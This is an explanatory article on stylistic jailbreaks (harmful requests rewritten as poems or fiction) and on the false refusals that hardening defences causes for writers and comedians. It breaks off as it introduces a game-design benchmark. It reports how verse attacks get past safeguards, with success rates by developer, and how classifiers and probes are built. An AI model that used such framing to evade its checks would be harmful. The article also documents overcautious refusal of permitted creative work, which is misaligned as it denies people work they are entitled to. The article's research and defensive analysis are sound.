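# The cost to writers and artists of defending AI models against stylistic attacks

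## What is a stylistic attack, and what does defending against one involve?

A stylistic attack is a harmful request written in verse, fiction or another unusual style to get it past an AI model's safeguards. The usual target is a chat model such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which answers requests in ordinary language. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with things like making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. The models refuse blunt requests fairly reliably, but are much less reliable when the same request is written as a poem.

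A developer can respond by hardening the system, which means changing the model or its filters to catch such requests more often. But poets, novelists and screenwriters work in verse and fiction for a living. Game designers need dialogue for their villains, comedians need jokes in bad taste, and illustrators describe scenes for an image generator to draw. A translator may need to put a violent ballad into English, and a teacher may want a rhyme about explosives for a chemistry class. When a hardened system refuses, blocks or downgrades a harmless request like these, that is a false refusal, and it hinders the person's work without making anyone safer.

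### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first trains on an enormous amount of text, learning to predict how a passage continues. At that stage, it will continue a dangerous passage as readily as any other. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer, which for a dangerous request is a refusal. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model makes many of those comparisons using written principles.

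With both methods, the model generalises from examples instead of looking up a rule, and the examples can't cover every request. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) explains this weakness with two ideas from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. In "mismatched generalisation", a request is unlike the examples used to train the model to refuse, but well within the range of text it can read. In "competing objectives", the training to be helpful and complete tasks conflicts with the training to refuse, and sometimes overrides it. A harmful request in an unusual literary form can exploit both.

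So developers put other layers around the model. The cheapest is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Developers also use safety classifiers, separate programs that flag requests or answers they classify as dangerous. A request classifier checks what the user typed before any answer reaches the user. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that returns a verdict (safe or unsafe), the policy category at issue and a confidence score. The application might then block a request flagged with high confidence as seeking help with a cyberattack, and pass a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

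An answer classifier checks what the model has written. Like a request classifier, it sees only half of the conversation, which is a problem when the language is figurative, because an answer can look innocent without the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company therefore replaced its separate request and answer classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the two together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50% more computation.

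To bring the computing power needed back down, Anthropic arranged the checks in two stages. A lightweight first check screens every exchange, and only those it flags go on to a second check that takes more computing power. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) instead of the text. The first check can be oversensitive without doing much harm to harmless users, because a flag sends the exchange to the second check instead of triggering a refusal.

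After a final flag, the system can refuse the request or use a fallback, sending it to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The company said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, that it had set the classifiers cautiously, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. At launch most requests touching biology or chemistry fell back, so the classifiers could plausibly have flagged a thriller set in a virology laboratory. A fallback is much better for the novelist than a refusal, but it is still a downgrade and belongs in the count of false refusals.

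### What the attack studies measured

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests in verse on 25 models. They succeeded on average 62% of the time when people had written the poems and about 43% when a machine had converted the requests into verse, compared with about 8% for a prose baseline.

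The 43% success rate for verse is more reliable than the 62%, which comes from twenty poems. The 43% comes from 1,200 standard test requests converted to verse, and the same requests in plain prose succeeded 8% of the time. Results varied widely by developer. The converted requests succeeded about 5% of the time against Anthropic's models, 9% against OpenAI's and 72% against DeepSeek's. Nobody yet knows which feature of a poem is responsible. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the team was still trying to separate the effects of verse, rhyme and metaphor. He also pointed out that a text can be rewritten in endless ways, and that some versions will look less alarming than the original.

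Developers have since replaced the models in that study. Its Anthropic models, for instance, were Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from November 2026. The weakness persisted through at least some of these replacements. In April 2026 Galisai and colleagues, from the same laboratory, reported on 31 models and a broader family of literary and scholarly styles. Plain harmful requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and restyled versions about 55% of the time, ranging from 37% to 65% by style. Anthropic's models again did best, at just under 17%. That is higher than their 5% in the poetry study, but the styles, the models and two of the three automated judges had changed, so the difference does not show that Anthropic's models became less resistant.

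Later evidence comes from a developer's own tests. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanied its release), Anthropic wrote that the model seemed somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar susceptibility to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5. It described these patterns as "not pervasive".

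These results don't show how the models treat harmless poems, because Bisconti and colleagues tested only harmful requests and scored refusals as safe. A model that refused all verse would have got a perfect score. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 2.27% of the harmful requests in prose but only 0.60% in verse, and smaller models generally resisted the attacks better than larger ones from the same developer. The researchers suggest that small models may fail to decode the figurative language, or may tend to refuse ambiguous or unusual inputs. If the second suggestion is right, some of the apparent robustness is wariness of unusual writing, which would also affect poets making harmless requests.

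The poetry study therefore measures only the benefit of hardening, which is how much harmful material it could catch. The 2026 follow-up has the same limit, though Galisai and colleagues mention other researchers' tests that mix harmless and harmful requests. Even the benefit is uncertain for a complete product, because the poetry study used default settings and did not examine the extra filters a company may run after the model.

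### Where a developer can harden the system

Every layer is a candidate. They differ in what they inspect, and so in what they can mistake for something else.

| Place | What it inspects | What hardening changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The request, and the intent the model infers from it | More practice at refusing harmful requests in unusual styles |
| System prompt | The same, under standing instructions | Stricter or more specific instructions |
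| Request classifier | The wording of the request, and any intent it can infer from that | New training examples, or a lower threshold for flagging |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | The same two adjustments |
| Answer classifier | The text the model produces | The same two adjustments |
| Exchange classifier | Request and answer together | The same two adjustments |

Checking a prompt's wording provides the least information. A murder ballad and a request for help with a murder may share most of their vocabulary, which is one reason defences wrongly flag harmless verse. Checking the answer can show whether the model has produced anything dangerous.

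*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a study that had to label thousands of model answers, has grading rules that show what "dangerous" might mean in that setting. A reply to a harmful request counts as compliance if it contains the harmful specifics, even inside a story, because the fiction does not change the information given. A reply that stays on the topic but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal. By that standard, a poisoning scene with no recipe is harmless, and the omission would bother few readers of detective fiction. But a safeguard that works this way has to let the model start writing, and the developer has to trust the check at the end.

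### Four outcomes and two rates

A test has to label each request harmful or harmless, though real requests can be less clear-cut. The system then either answers the request or stops it, which here includes falling back to a weaker model. The four possible outcomes are harmful requests stopped, harmful requests answered, harmless requests stopped and harmless requests answered. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests in verse or fiction, 100 are harmful.

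| | Stopped | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 (refused) | 9,801 (answered) | 9,900 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the system stops, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, blocks or downgrades, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Suppose that hardening raises the catch rate to 95% and the false-refusal rate to 2%. The system then stops 15 more harmful requests and 99 more harmless ones. The trade may be worthwhile, but the one-point rise affects more requests than the 15-point rise because there are 99 times as many harmless requests as harmful ones.

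Researchers report the same quantities under other names. An attack success rate is 100% minus the catch rate, so the 43% for machine-made verse corresponds to a catch rate of about 57%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* uses a harmful-compliance rate and a benign-refusal rate, and counts a reply that only asks for clarification as neither compliance nor refusal.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones, across seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of benign ones. With the system prompt used on the company's consumer site, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. Adding the system prompt hardens a single layer of the defense, and it seems to cause few extra refusals. However, the test left out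 the production classifiers and counted only requests that the model declined, so the 0.34% would not include fallbacks. The benign requests were on sensitive subjects, and the card gives no separate rate for verse or fiction.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). False refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Airavata, the model with the highest rate, still complied with 11.70% of the harmful requests, so its users faced many refusals without getting dependable protection. Because this comparison is between different models, it does not show that a single model can be hardened without refusing more harmless requests. Lowering a classifier's flagging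 threshold makes it block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

Better design can reduce both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic says that its first generation of classifiers, aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the newer two-stage system, which the company also found harder to break.

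The 0.05% figure is an average over all traffic, so it could hide a high rate of refusals for poetry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) broke down the first generation's mistakes by material and reported that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in an easier chemistry test and 26% of those in a harder one. The same classifiers raised the overall refusal rate by only a fraction of a percentage point. Larger classifiers generally did better, which suggests that the errors came from limited ability and might shrink with time.

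## Why would a defence against harmful verse block harmless verse?

A safeguard may learn from its training examples to react to verse itself, or to alarming words that poems and stories contain for innocent reasons, rather than to harmful content. Some literary requests are also hard for anyone to judge, because a full answer would include instructions that work in real life.

### Learning the form instead of the intent

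Shortcut learning occurs when a model gets its training examples right by using a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. In a well-known case recalled by Kim and Kim (2026) in *Refuse without Refusal*, models trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another could do so from shared words and negations, without using the sentences' meaning. Such a model seems competent until it is tested on an example where the feature does not accompany the right answer.

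Suppose a developer wants to harden a safety classifier against stylistic attacks and adds 1,000 harmful poems to training data that contains only 10 harmless ones. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the error between its output and each example's label. On these 1,010 poems, the rule "flag anything in verse" is right 99% of the time. Once the classifier has learned this rule, there is little to push it to learn the much harder task of identifying the request in each poem, because doing so would correct only ten mistakes.

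Now the developer adds 1,000 harmless poems. The same rule is wrong about half the time, and every harmless poem it flags produces a correction. To reduce the errors, the classifier has to distinguish the harmful poems from the harmless ones. If the two groups are otherwise alike, it can do this only by using the content of the request.

| | Lopsided set | After adding 1,000 harmless poems |
|---|---|---|
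| Harmful poems | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless poems | 10 | 1,010 |
| Accuracy of "flag anything in verse" | 1,000 of 1,010 (99%) | 1,000 of 2,010 (50%) |
| Odds that a poem is harmful | 100 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |

The odds matter even if the classifier treats verse as one piece of evidence among several. Suppose half of the prose examples are harmful. In the lopsided set, verse then multiplies the odds of harm by 100, so if the classifier would give a request a 1% chance of being harmful in prose, it gives the same request about a 50% chance in verse. With the extra poems, the multiplier drops to 0.99 and the rating stays at 1%. Real classifiers don't combine evidence this neatly, but the effect is in the same direction.

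The rule would not be 99% accurate with real users, because most of their poems are harmless. If the 10,000 requests in the earlier hypothetical were all in verse, the rule would be right about the 100 harmful ones and wrong about the other 9,900.

A developer could easily end up with training data in which most requests written in verse are harmful. Harmful ones are easy to produce in bulk. Bisconti and colleagues, for example, automatically converted 1,200 harmful requests into verse. Ordinary users supply few harmless ones, since most people who want a poem presumably ask for it in prose.

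Training data for safety classifiers already contains imbalances this extreme, though the known case concerns the wording of refusals rather than verse. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited a widely used dataset and found 10,651 answers in which a model refused a harmful request, none of them labelled "harmful". Classifiers trained on such data often treated refusal wording as a sign that an answer was harmless, even when the rest of the answer was harmful. Classifiers trained on more varied data did this much less. This shortcut lets harmful material through instead of blocking harmless material, but both errors can arise from the same kind of imbalance.

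An experiment on refusals is closer to the example with the poems. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a safety training set and used another model to remove only the harmful part of each. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on only the harmful originals, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones.

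The harmless examples need to resemble the harmful ones. Mixing in a general collection of harmless instructions lowered the rate only to 71%. The developer in the example would have the same problem after adding 1,000 harmless requests in prose, because harmful poems would still outnumber harmless ones by 100 to 1.

Xue and colleagues also reworded the cleaned-up requests to make them less and less like the originals, and the figure fell from 71% to 45%. By analogy, a hardened system should be more likely to refuse a chemistry teacher's rhyme about explosives than a sonnet about daffodils. The percentages are probably much higher than they would be for a commercial product, because the model started with few safeguards and the test requests closely resembled its training examples.

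Training a model only on refusals can also make it refuse requests well outside the subject of the training. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests, using only examples of refusals. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless part of XSTest, 250 prompts that resemble dangerous ones, up from 2% before the training, and tests on harmful requests alone would not have revealed this.

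A defence against harmful verse may block harmless verse because poetic form is easier to learn to detect than harm. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) suggests this, though it did not train a defence. The study examined only attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the words before it, in one open model. Attention patterns separated verse from prose almost perfectly but were much less accurate at predicting whether the model's answer was safe. All the requests were harmful, so the study did not test whether these patterns could show if a user meant harm.

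Other parts of a network may carry more information about harm. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested a probe on harmful and harmless prose requests with matched wording and sentence structure. Given one request of each kind, the probe scored the harmful one higher 99% of the time. A comparison probe that used only surface features did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. So a safeguard can learn to recognise harmful content, at least in prose, if surface features don't distinguish harmful from harmless requests in its training data.

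### A detector that reacted to the wrapper

Bosco and Srinivasan also directly tested whether a detector reacts to the packaging of a request. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a small open model, and the detector was again a probe. They trained one version on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, all in plain form. When they then put harmless requests inside a wrapper, the kind of text attackers place around a harmful request, the detector flagged 78% of them.

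The researchers then trained a second version, adding wrapped harmful and harmless requests to the training data. The wrapped harmless requests served as hard negatives, meaning harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. This version flagged every wrapped harmful request and none of the wrapped harmless ones.

The version with the 78% error rate had seen no wrappers in training, so it could not have learned to associate wrappers with harm from lopsided counts. The probe apparently just classified wrapped text as more similar to the harmful examples than to the harmless ones. If verse has a similar effect, a safeguard could flag harmless poems even if its developer left all verse out of the training data.

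Bosco and Srinivasan give no separate sample size for this result, but their standard setup used 100 harmless requests per condition. They repeated the test on four more models with 100 requests in each group:

| Model | Wrapped harmless requests flagged, plain training | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
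| Zamba2-7B, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

The two Zamba2-7B rows show probes at different places in the same network. At one place, the hard negatives made no difference because a simple probe there could not distinguish wrapped harmless requests from harmful ones. A result of 0 out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

The bigger limit is that the wrapper was a jailbreak template, not verse. A template repeats the same text around every request, while poems differ in metre, vocabulary, length and imagery. A safeguard would therefore probably need many more examples to learn that verse doesn't indicate harm. The repair was also specific to the wrapper. The study's detector still flagged 21% of harmless requests from the harder part of OR-Bench.

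### Alarming words

A safeguard can also block harmless text because of a single word. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a classifier may flag because of "bomb". The paper's new classifier still flags 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. School and library web filters that match keywords make the same mistake more crudely.

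A single word can have a large effect on whether a model refuses a harmless request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that open models were refusing and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a neutral word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points.

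In another test, the researchers added one unrelated harm word to harmful requests that the models had been answering, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because an added word can change what a request appears to mean. When they added alarming words to harmless requests, the model they studied most closely nearly always treated the extra word as part of the request when it refused. The synonym test mostly avoids this problem, although language models rather than people checked that each synonym preserved the meaning. All eight models were fairly small, and all the prompts were in English.

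Part of the cause may be the way developers write refusals for training. A typical example pairs a harmful request with a stock apology followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim trained models with and without the apology. Trained with the apology, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Trained on the explanations alone, it answered 71%, including the balloon question. Dropping the apology left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. An explanation has to mention the actual danger, but the same apology follows every harmful request, whatever is wrong with it. Kim and Kim argue that the model therefore learns to connect the apology with the surface wording those requests share.

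Fiction is bound to contain many alarming words, because a detective story needs a body and a war poem needs guns. In the rankings by Zhang and colleagues, the words that pushed models furthest towards refusal included sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime, which a serious novel about abuse or racism can hardly avoid. Figurative language adds more, because many English idioms come from violence, as when a comedian kills, a joke bombs or critics savage a play.

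López-Ávila and colleagues drew up 18 types of harmless prompt that look dangerous, to use as training material. Eight of them come up often in creative work. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Why it is harmless | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | The word also has an innocent meaning | "How do I shoot a night scene on a phone?" |
| Figurative language | The violence is an idiom | "Write a toast to a comic who killed last night" |
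| Safe targets | Nobody can hurt the object of the verb | "When should the stagehand kill the lights?" |
| Fictional characters | The dark theme belongs to a story | "Why does Macbeth murder Duncan?" |
| Privacy of fictional characters | The person does not exist | "What is Sherlock Holmes's home address?" |
| Historical events | The request is for facts about a conflict or atrocity | "What did soldiers at the Somme write home about?" |
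| Political metaphors | Campaign language is full of warfare | "Write a headline about a battleground state" |
| Journalism and satire | Exaggeration is normal in the genre | "Write a column demanding prison for slow walkers" |

The other ten types are professional contexts, definitions, discrimination against things that aren't groups of people, impossible forms of discrimination against real groups, public information about organisations, the public records of real people, statistics, religious doctrine, policy terminology, and harmless terms from other cultures that sound dangerous out of context.

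The finished set has 11,955 prompts, divided very unevenly among types. It includes 3,302 homonyms and 2,537 figurative expressions, but only 89 examples of journalism or satire and 65 about fictional characters. No type covers verse. Training on this set would give a model many examples of "kill" as an idiom and probably very few harmless poems.

AI models may currently be more lenient with requests that sound literary. When Zhang and colleagues added words such as "poetic" or "whimsical" to harmless requests that one model had been refusing, refusals fell by 30 points. The attack studies suggest that models are similarly lenient with harmful requests in a literary style, and hardening tries to remove that leniency. If the developer hardens a model with a set of mostly harmful poems, the model could start to treat literary style as a reason to refuse, even when the request is harmless.

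### Requests that really are ambiguous

López-Ávila and colleagues ran every candidate prompt for their set through a safety classifier to remove any that were truly harmful. It rejected 6 of the 95 prompts for journalism and satire, narrowly the highest share of any type. The classifier may have relied on shortcuts in some of these cases, but other rejections may have been correct, because some readers can take a satirical call for violence as incitement even if others take it as a joke.

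Technical detail in fiction raises the same problem. Suppose a thriller writer asks for a realistic scene in which a chemist makes a nerve agent. One good answer describes the chemist's fear, the improvised equipment and the neighbour knocking at the door. Another gives quantities and temperatures. Both are realistic, but someone with no interest in the novel could use the second as instructions.

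The attack studies show that a developer can't treat literary form as proof that a request is harmless, though they don't establish how often an honest novelist's request would produce usable instructions.

A model is sometimes right to refuse a request for fiction. If the writer insists on a working procedure, the request is harmful because anyone could use the answer. Refusing it is not a false refusal, even if the writer is honest and loses something as a result. But if the scene would work without the procedure, refusing to write it at all is a false refusal, because the model could have left out the dangerous details.

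Better training data can't remove all of this ambiguity. If 99 novelists and one attacker send exactly the same words, a safeguard that sees only those words has to treat all 100 people alike, so it either frustrates the novelists or helps the attacker. Background information might help tell them apart, but an attacker can also claim to be a novelist.

People who label test data also disagree about what counts as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier of the same name, reviews the classifier's apparent mistakes. Some of the requests it missed hid harmful content in elaborate stories or role-play. Others were harmful only in the context of a longer conversation, which the classifier could not see. But in a substantial share of the apparent misses, the label was debatable. The test counted the phrase "wipe out the competition" as harmful, along with a request for the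 personal data of Frodo Baggins, the hobbit in *The Lord of the Rings*. López-Ávila and colleagues list private information about fictional characters among their harmless types, so blocking the Frodo request would be correct on one test and a false refusal on the other.

Labels like these can feed back into training. If labellers mark every doubtful story or poem as harmful to be safe, the training data will have fewer examples labelled harmless and more labelled harmful, which makes it more lopsided.

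## How often do AI systems refuse harmless creative work?

AI systems refuse some harmless creative work, but the evidence doesn't give a dependable overall rate. The most striking figure comes from a moderation tool that flagged 69% of real television scripts, but OpenAI has since replaced the tool, and a flag did not always stop the user. The most recent figures come from a benchmark with only a few dozen prompts. Two other studies collected the experiences of comedians and Reddit users, who can describe what kinds of work AI systems refuse but not how often.

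### Television scripts in 2023

During the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues gave ChatGPT synopses of existing television shows to see whether it could write scripts as well as professionals. It refused so often that they decided to study its content moderation instead, in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024).

The researchers collected 3,309 synopses, up to three for every first-season episode of the 100 most-watched shows in the United States. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models write scripts from these, and also found 81 real scripts from the same shows. They then ran all the synopses and scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a safety classifier that scores a text from 0 to 1 in eleven categories and flags it if any score passes that category's threshold, which was about 0.62 for violence.

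| Scripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Real scripts, all ratings | 69.1% |
| Real scripts rated TV-PG | 50% |
| Real scripts rated TV-14 | 71% |
| Scripts by GPT-3.5 | 18.6% |
| Scripts by GPT-4 | 17.2% |

A TV-PG rating warns that a show may not suit younger children, and a TV-14 rating warns that it may not suit children under 14. OpenAI required its users to be at least 13, so its tool flagged a lot of material rated acceptable on American television for viewers of about that age. The figure for each rating is based on only some of the 81 scripts, so it is less certain than the overall figure.

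Violence was the main reason for the flags. The five shows with the most flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, each with more than 45% flagged. Scripts for the animated shows, which included *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*, were also flagged often, mostly because of high harassment scores.

Length may partly explain the large gap between real and generated scripts. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while those generated with the researchers' chosen prompt averaged 576 words in their pilot test. A text twenty times as long is much more likely to include a fight. The models may also have toned the stories down. With the longest synopses, which describe an episode scene by scene, the tool flagged the prompts more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them. A low flag rate for generated scripts could therefore mean that the model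 left out violent parts that a screenwriter might well have wanted.

When the researchers tried ChatGPT in the second half of 2023, some flagged text stayed readable with an orange warning, and some disappeared with a red notice. ChatGPT still responded to flagged prompts. The moderation tool the researchers could run in bulk returned flags and scores but did not distinguish warnings from removals, so the audit can't show what share of scripts ChatGPT would have hidden, which could be well below 69%.

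The audit could also miss refusals. GPT-4 sometimes declined to write a script, and an apology contains nothing violent for a moderation tool to flag. Some outputs counted as unflagged scripts may therefore have been refusals.

### What has changed since

Within weeks of the audit, OpenAI replaced the version of the moderation tool that Mahomed and colleagues had tested. Their preliminary tests of the new version showed major changes, and they could no longer run the old one. The 69% figure therefore applies only to the old version of this one tool.

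Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's models have since become more permissive, though it comes from tests on encyclopedia text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. OpenAI also says that GPT-5 refuses fewer requests.

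Comparing those rates with the 69% doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone, because the tasks were different. Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone would give the models little reason to refuse except the subject itself, while a script for *Game of Thrones* gives them many other reasons.

Refusals can change without notice. Dai and colleagues repeated their test every two weeks during the summer of 2025. In August, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. A novelist whose plot involved either subject could have had a request accepted one month and refused the next by the same model.

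### Whose stories the filters flag

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five moderation services treat stories about some groups of people worse than others. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier television audit. The study covered nine groups: men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people.

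The study's creative material consisted of plot summaries of films and television episodes. A summary counted as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13, TV-14 or milder. The summaries and a test set from OpenAI made up 23,722 texts of the kind that a generative AI system might handle. The comparison material was more than 540,000 online comments and other short texts.

For each group, they divided the share of acceptable texts about that group that a service flagged by the share it flagged overall. A result of 2 means that the service wrongly flagged texts about the group twice as often as usual. Three of the services return a simple flag, and their results on the generative AI texts were:

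| Service | Acceptable texts flagged | Worst-affected group | Compared with the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 3% | Men | 5.05 times |
| Llama Guard | 6% | Non-Christians | 2.35 times |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | 8% | Men | 2.96 times |

The overall rates are far below those for real scripts, but a plot summary is an easier test because it mentions a murder in a sentence, where a script would act it out over several pages. The researchers got Claude's 8% using a prompt that Anthropic had published to show customers how to moderate users' posts with Claude, so it doesn't measure the share of stories that Claude itself would refuse to write.

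Men did worst with two of the services, even though on comments and other short texts the marginalised group in each pair generally did worse, with race as the exception. The creative texts showed no such clear pattern. One plausible reason is that the films and shows tagged as being about men contain more shootings. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged creative texts for each service and found violence in 32 of those flagged by Claude and 29 of those flagged by OpenAI. They acknowledge that plots differ between groups in ways they did not account for, so the characters' identity can't explain the whole difference.

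The evidence is stronger for non-Christian religions. Every service treated texts about them worse in a statistical analysis that controlled for text length and the other groups mentioned, although that analysis combined stories with online comments. The reasons for flagging acceptable texts also tended to differ by group. The services were more likely to flag texts about disabled people for self-harm, texts about non-Christians for hate, and texts about either gay or straight people for sexual content.

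Another test came closer to isolating the effect of identity by using short phrases that differed only in the identity term, with no violent plot that could also trigger a flag. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged phrases with LGBT terms at 3.59 times the overall rate, and those with terms for straight people at 1.83 times. It flagged none for most of the other groups. Like a filter that reacts to "bomb" in a question about a school test, the tool reacted to a word in a harmless phrase, but here the word described a person.

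### What comedians could not write

In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Love and colleagues (2024) studied how these safeguards affect professional writers. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, ran workshops for 20 comedians who already used AI in their work. The first was at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the others were online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, then filled in questionnaires and joined a discussion.

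The comedians had trouble with sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One said that a model had interpreted the comedian's dark material as a sign of suicidal intentions and stopped producing anything. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion instead. A third participant pointed out that, by contrast, the model had written a monologue from the perspective of a white man without objection.

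Some of the unfairness came from the choice of forbidden subjects. One participant had to find other ways of saying "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and argued that comedians of colour would have to do this more often because they have more reason to write about such things. A filter could therefore apply the same rule to everyone and still block more of one group's work.

The comedians also objected that the filtering happened too early. A comic may write ten tasteless or cruel jokes, work out what is funny about one of them, and throw the others away. A safeguard that blocks the first draft stops the writer from getting that far. "A writer is going to moderate themselves," one of them said. This is a good argument for allowing offensive jokes, which do no harm in a notebook, but it is weaker for a working poison recipe, which is dangerous as soon as someone has it.

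Mirowski and colleagues did not count refusals, and their study was likely to elicit many reports of them. They expected complaints about censorship before they started, and they asked participants about problems with moderation. They acknowledge that such questions can influence the answers. The models in the study are also from 2023.

Many of the comedians also found the material bland, even when the model did not refuse. The group's answers gave the tools an average of 54.6 out of 100 on a standard index of support for creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Safety training may have contributed to the blandness, but refusal rates don't capture it because a dull joke counts as an answered request.

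### What users complain about

A much larger set of complaints comes from Reddit. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) is a study of 130 posts and 3,839 comments about the moderation of AI tools, mostly from people making fiction or art. The researchers chose the posts at random from 1,123 relevant ones collected in October 2024. The posts covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity and the image generator in Microsoft's Copilot.

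Users of all six tools complained that the safeguards ignored the creative purpose of a request, flagging horror and fantasy as violent and romance as sexual. Users of five tools also described blocks that seemed to have no basis. One person who asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for a portrait found that it rejected the word "headshot". Another asked for pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of the four images. Gemini refused to write a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps, on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

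These accounts can't be used to calculate how often AI tools refuse harmless requests, because the researchers searched for posts containing words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", which people tend to use when something has gone wrong. Users whose requests succeeded had little reason to post. Some of the complaints may also be about requests that the tools were right to block, which is hard to judge because Reddit posts give only the user's side.

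The posts are better evidence of how false refusals affect users. One user described rewriting a message ten times to find the word that had triggered the filter, which used up a limited allowance of messages. Another lost access to an OpenAI account and took five months to get it back. Of the 14 tools whose policies the researchers read, only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not blocked requests.

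One former DALL-E user had become so wary of warnings that they would think of an idea and then not try it. Refusal rates don't count requests that people never send. The measured rate could fall if the most frustrated users leave.

Users also complained in August 2026 that Google had tightened the filters in its Gemini app, but complaints alone can't establish that. Filters can treat the same request differently from one attempt to the next, so a user who is blocked several times in a week may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the rules have changed. A popular post can also prompt others to notice blocks they would previously have ignored. Confirming a change would take a statement from Google or results from the same prompts run before and after that month.

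### Game-design prompts in 2026

*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) provides the most recent direct evidence, although it was not designed to measure refusals. It tested how well AI tools can help design interactive narratives, meaning games and other stories in which the audience affects what happens. The tasks include writing dialogue, inventing characters, designing puzzles and drawing maps.

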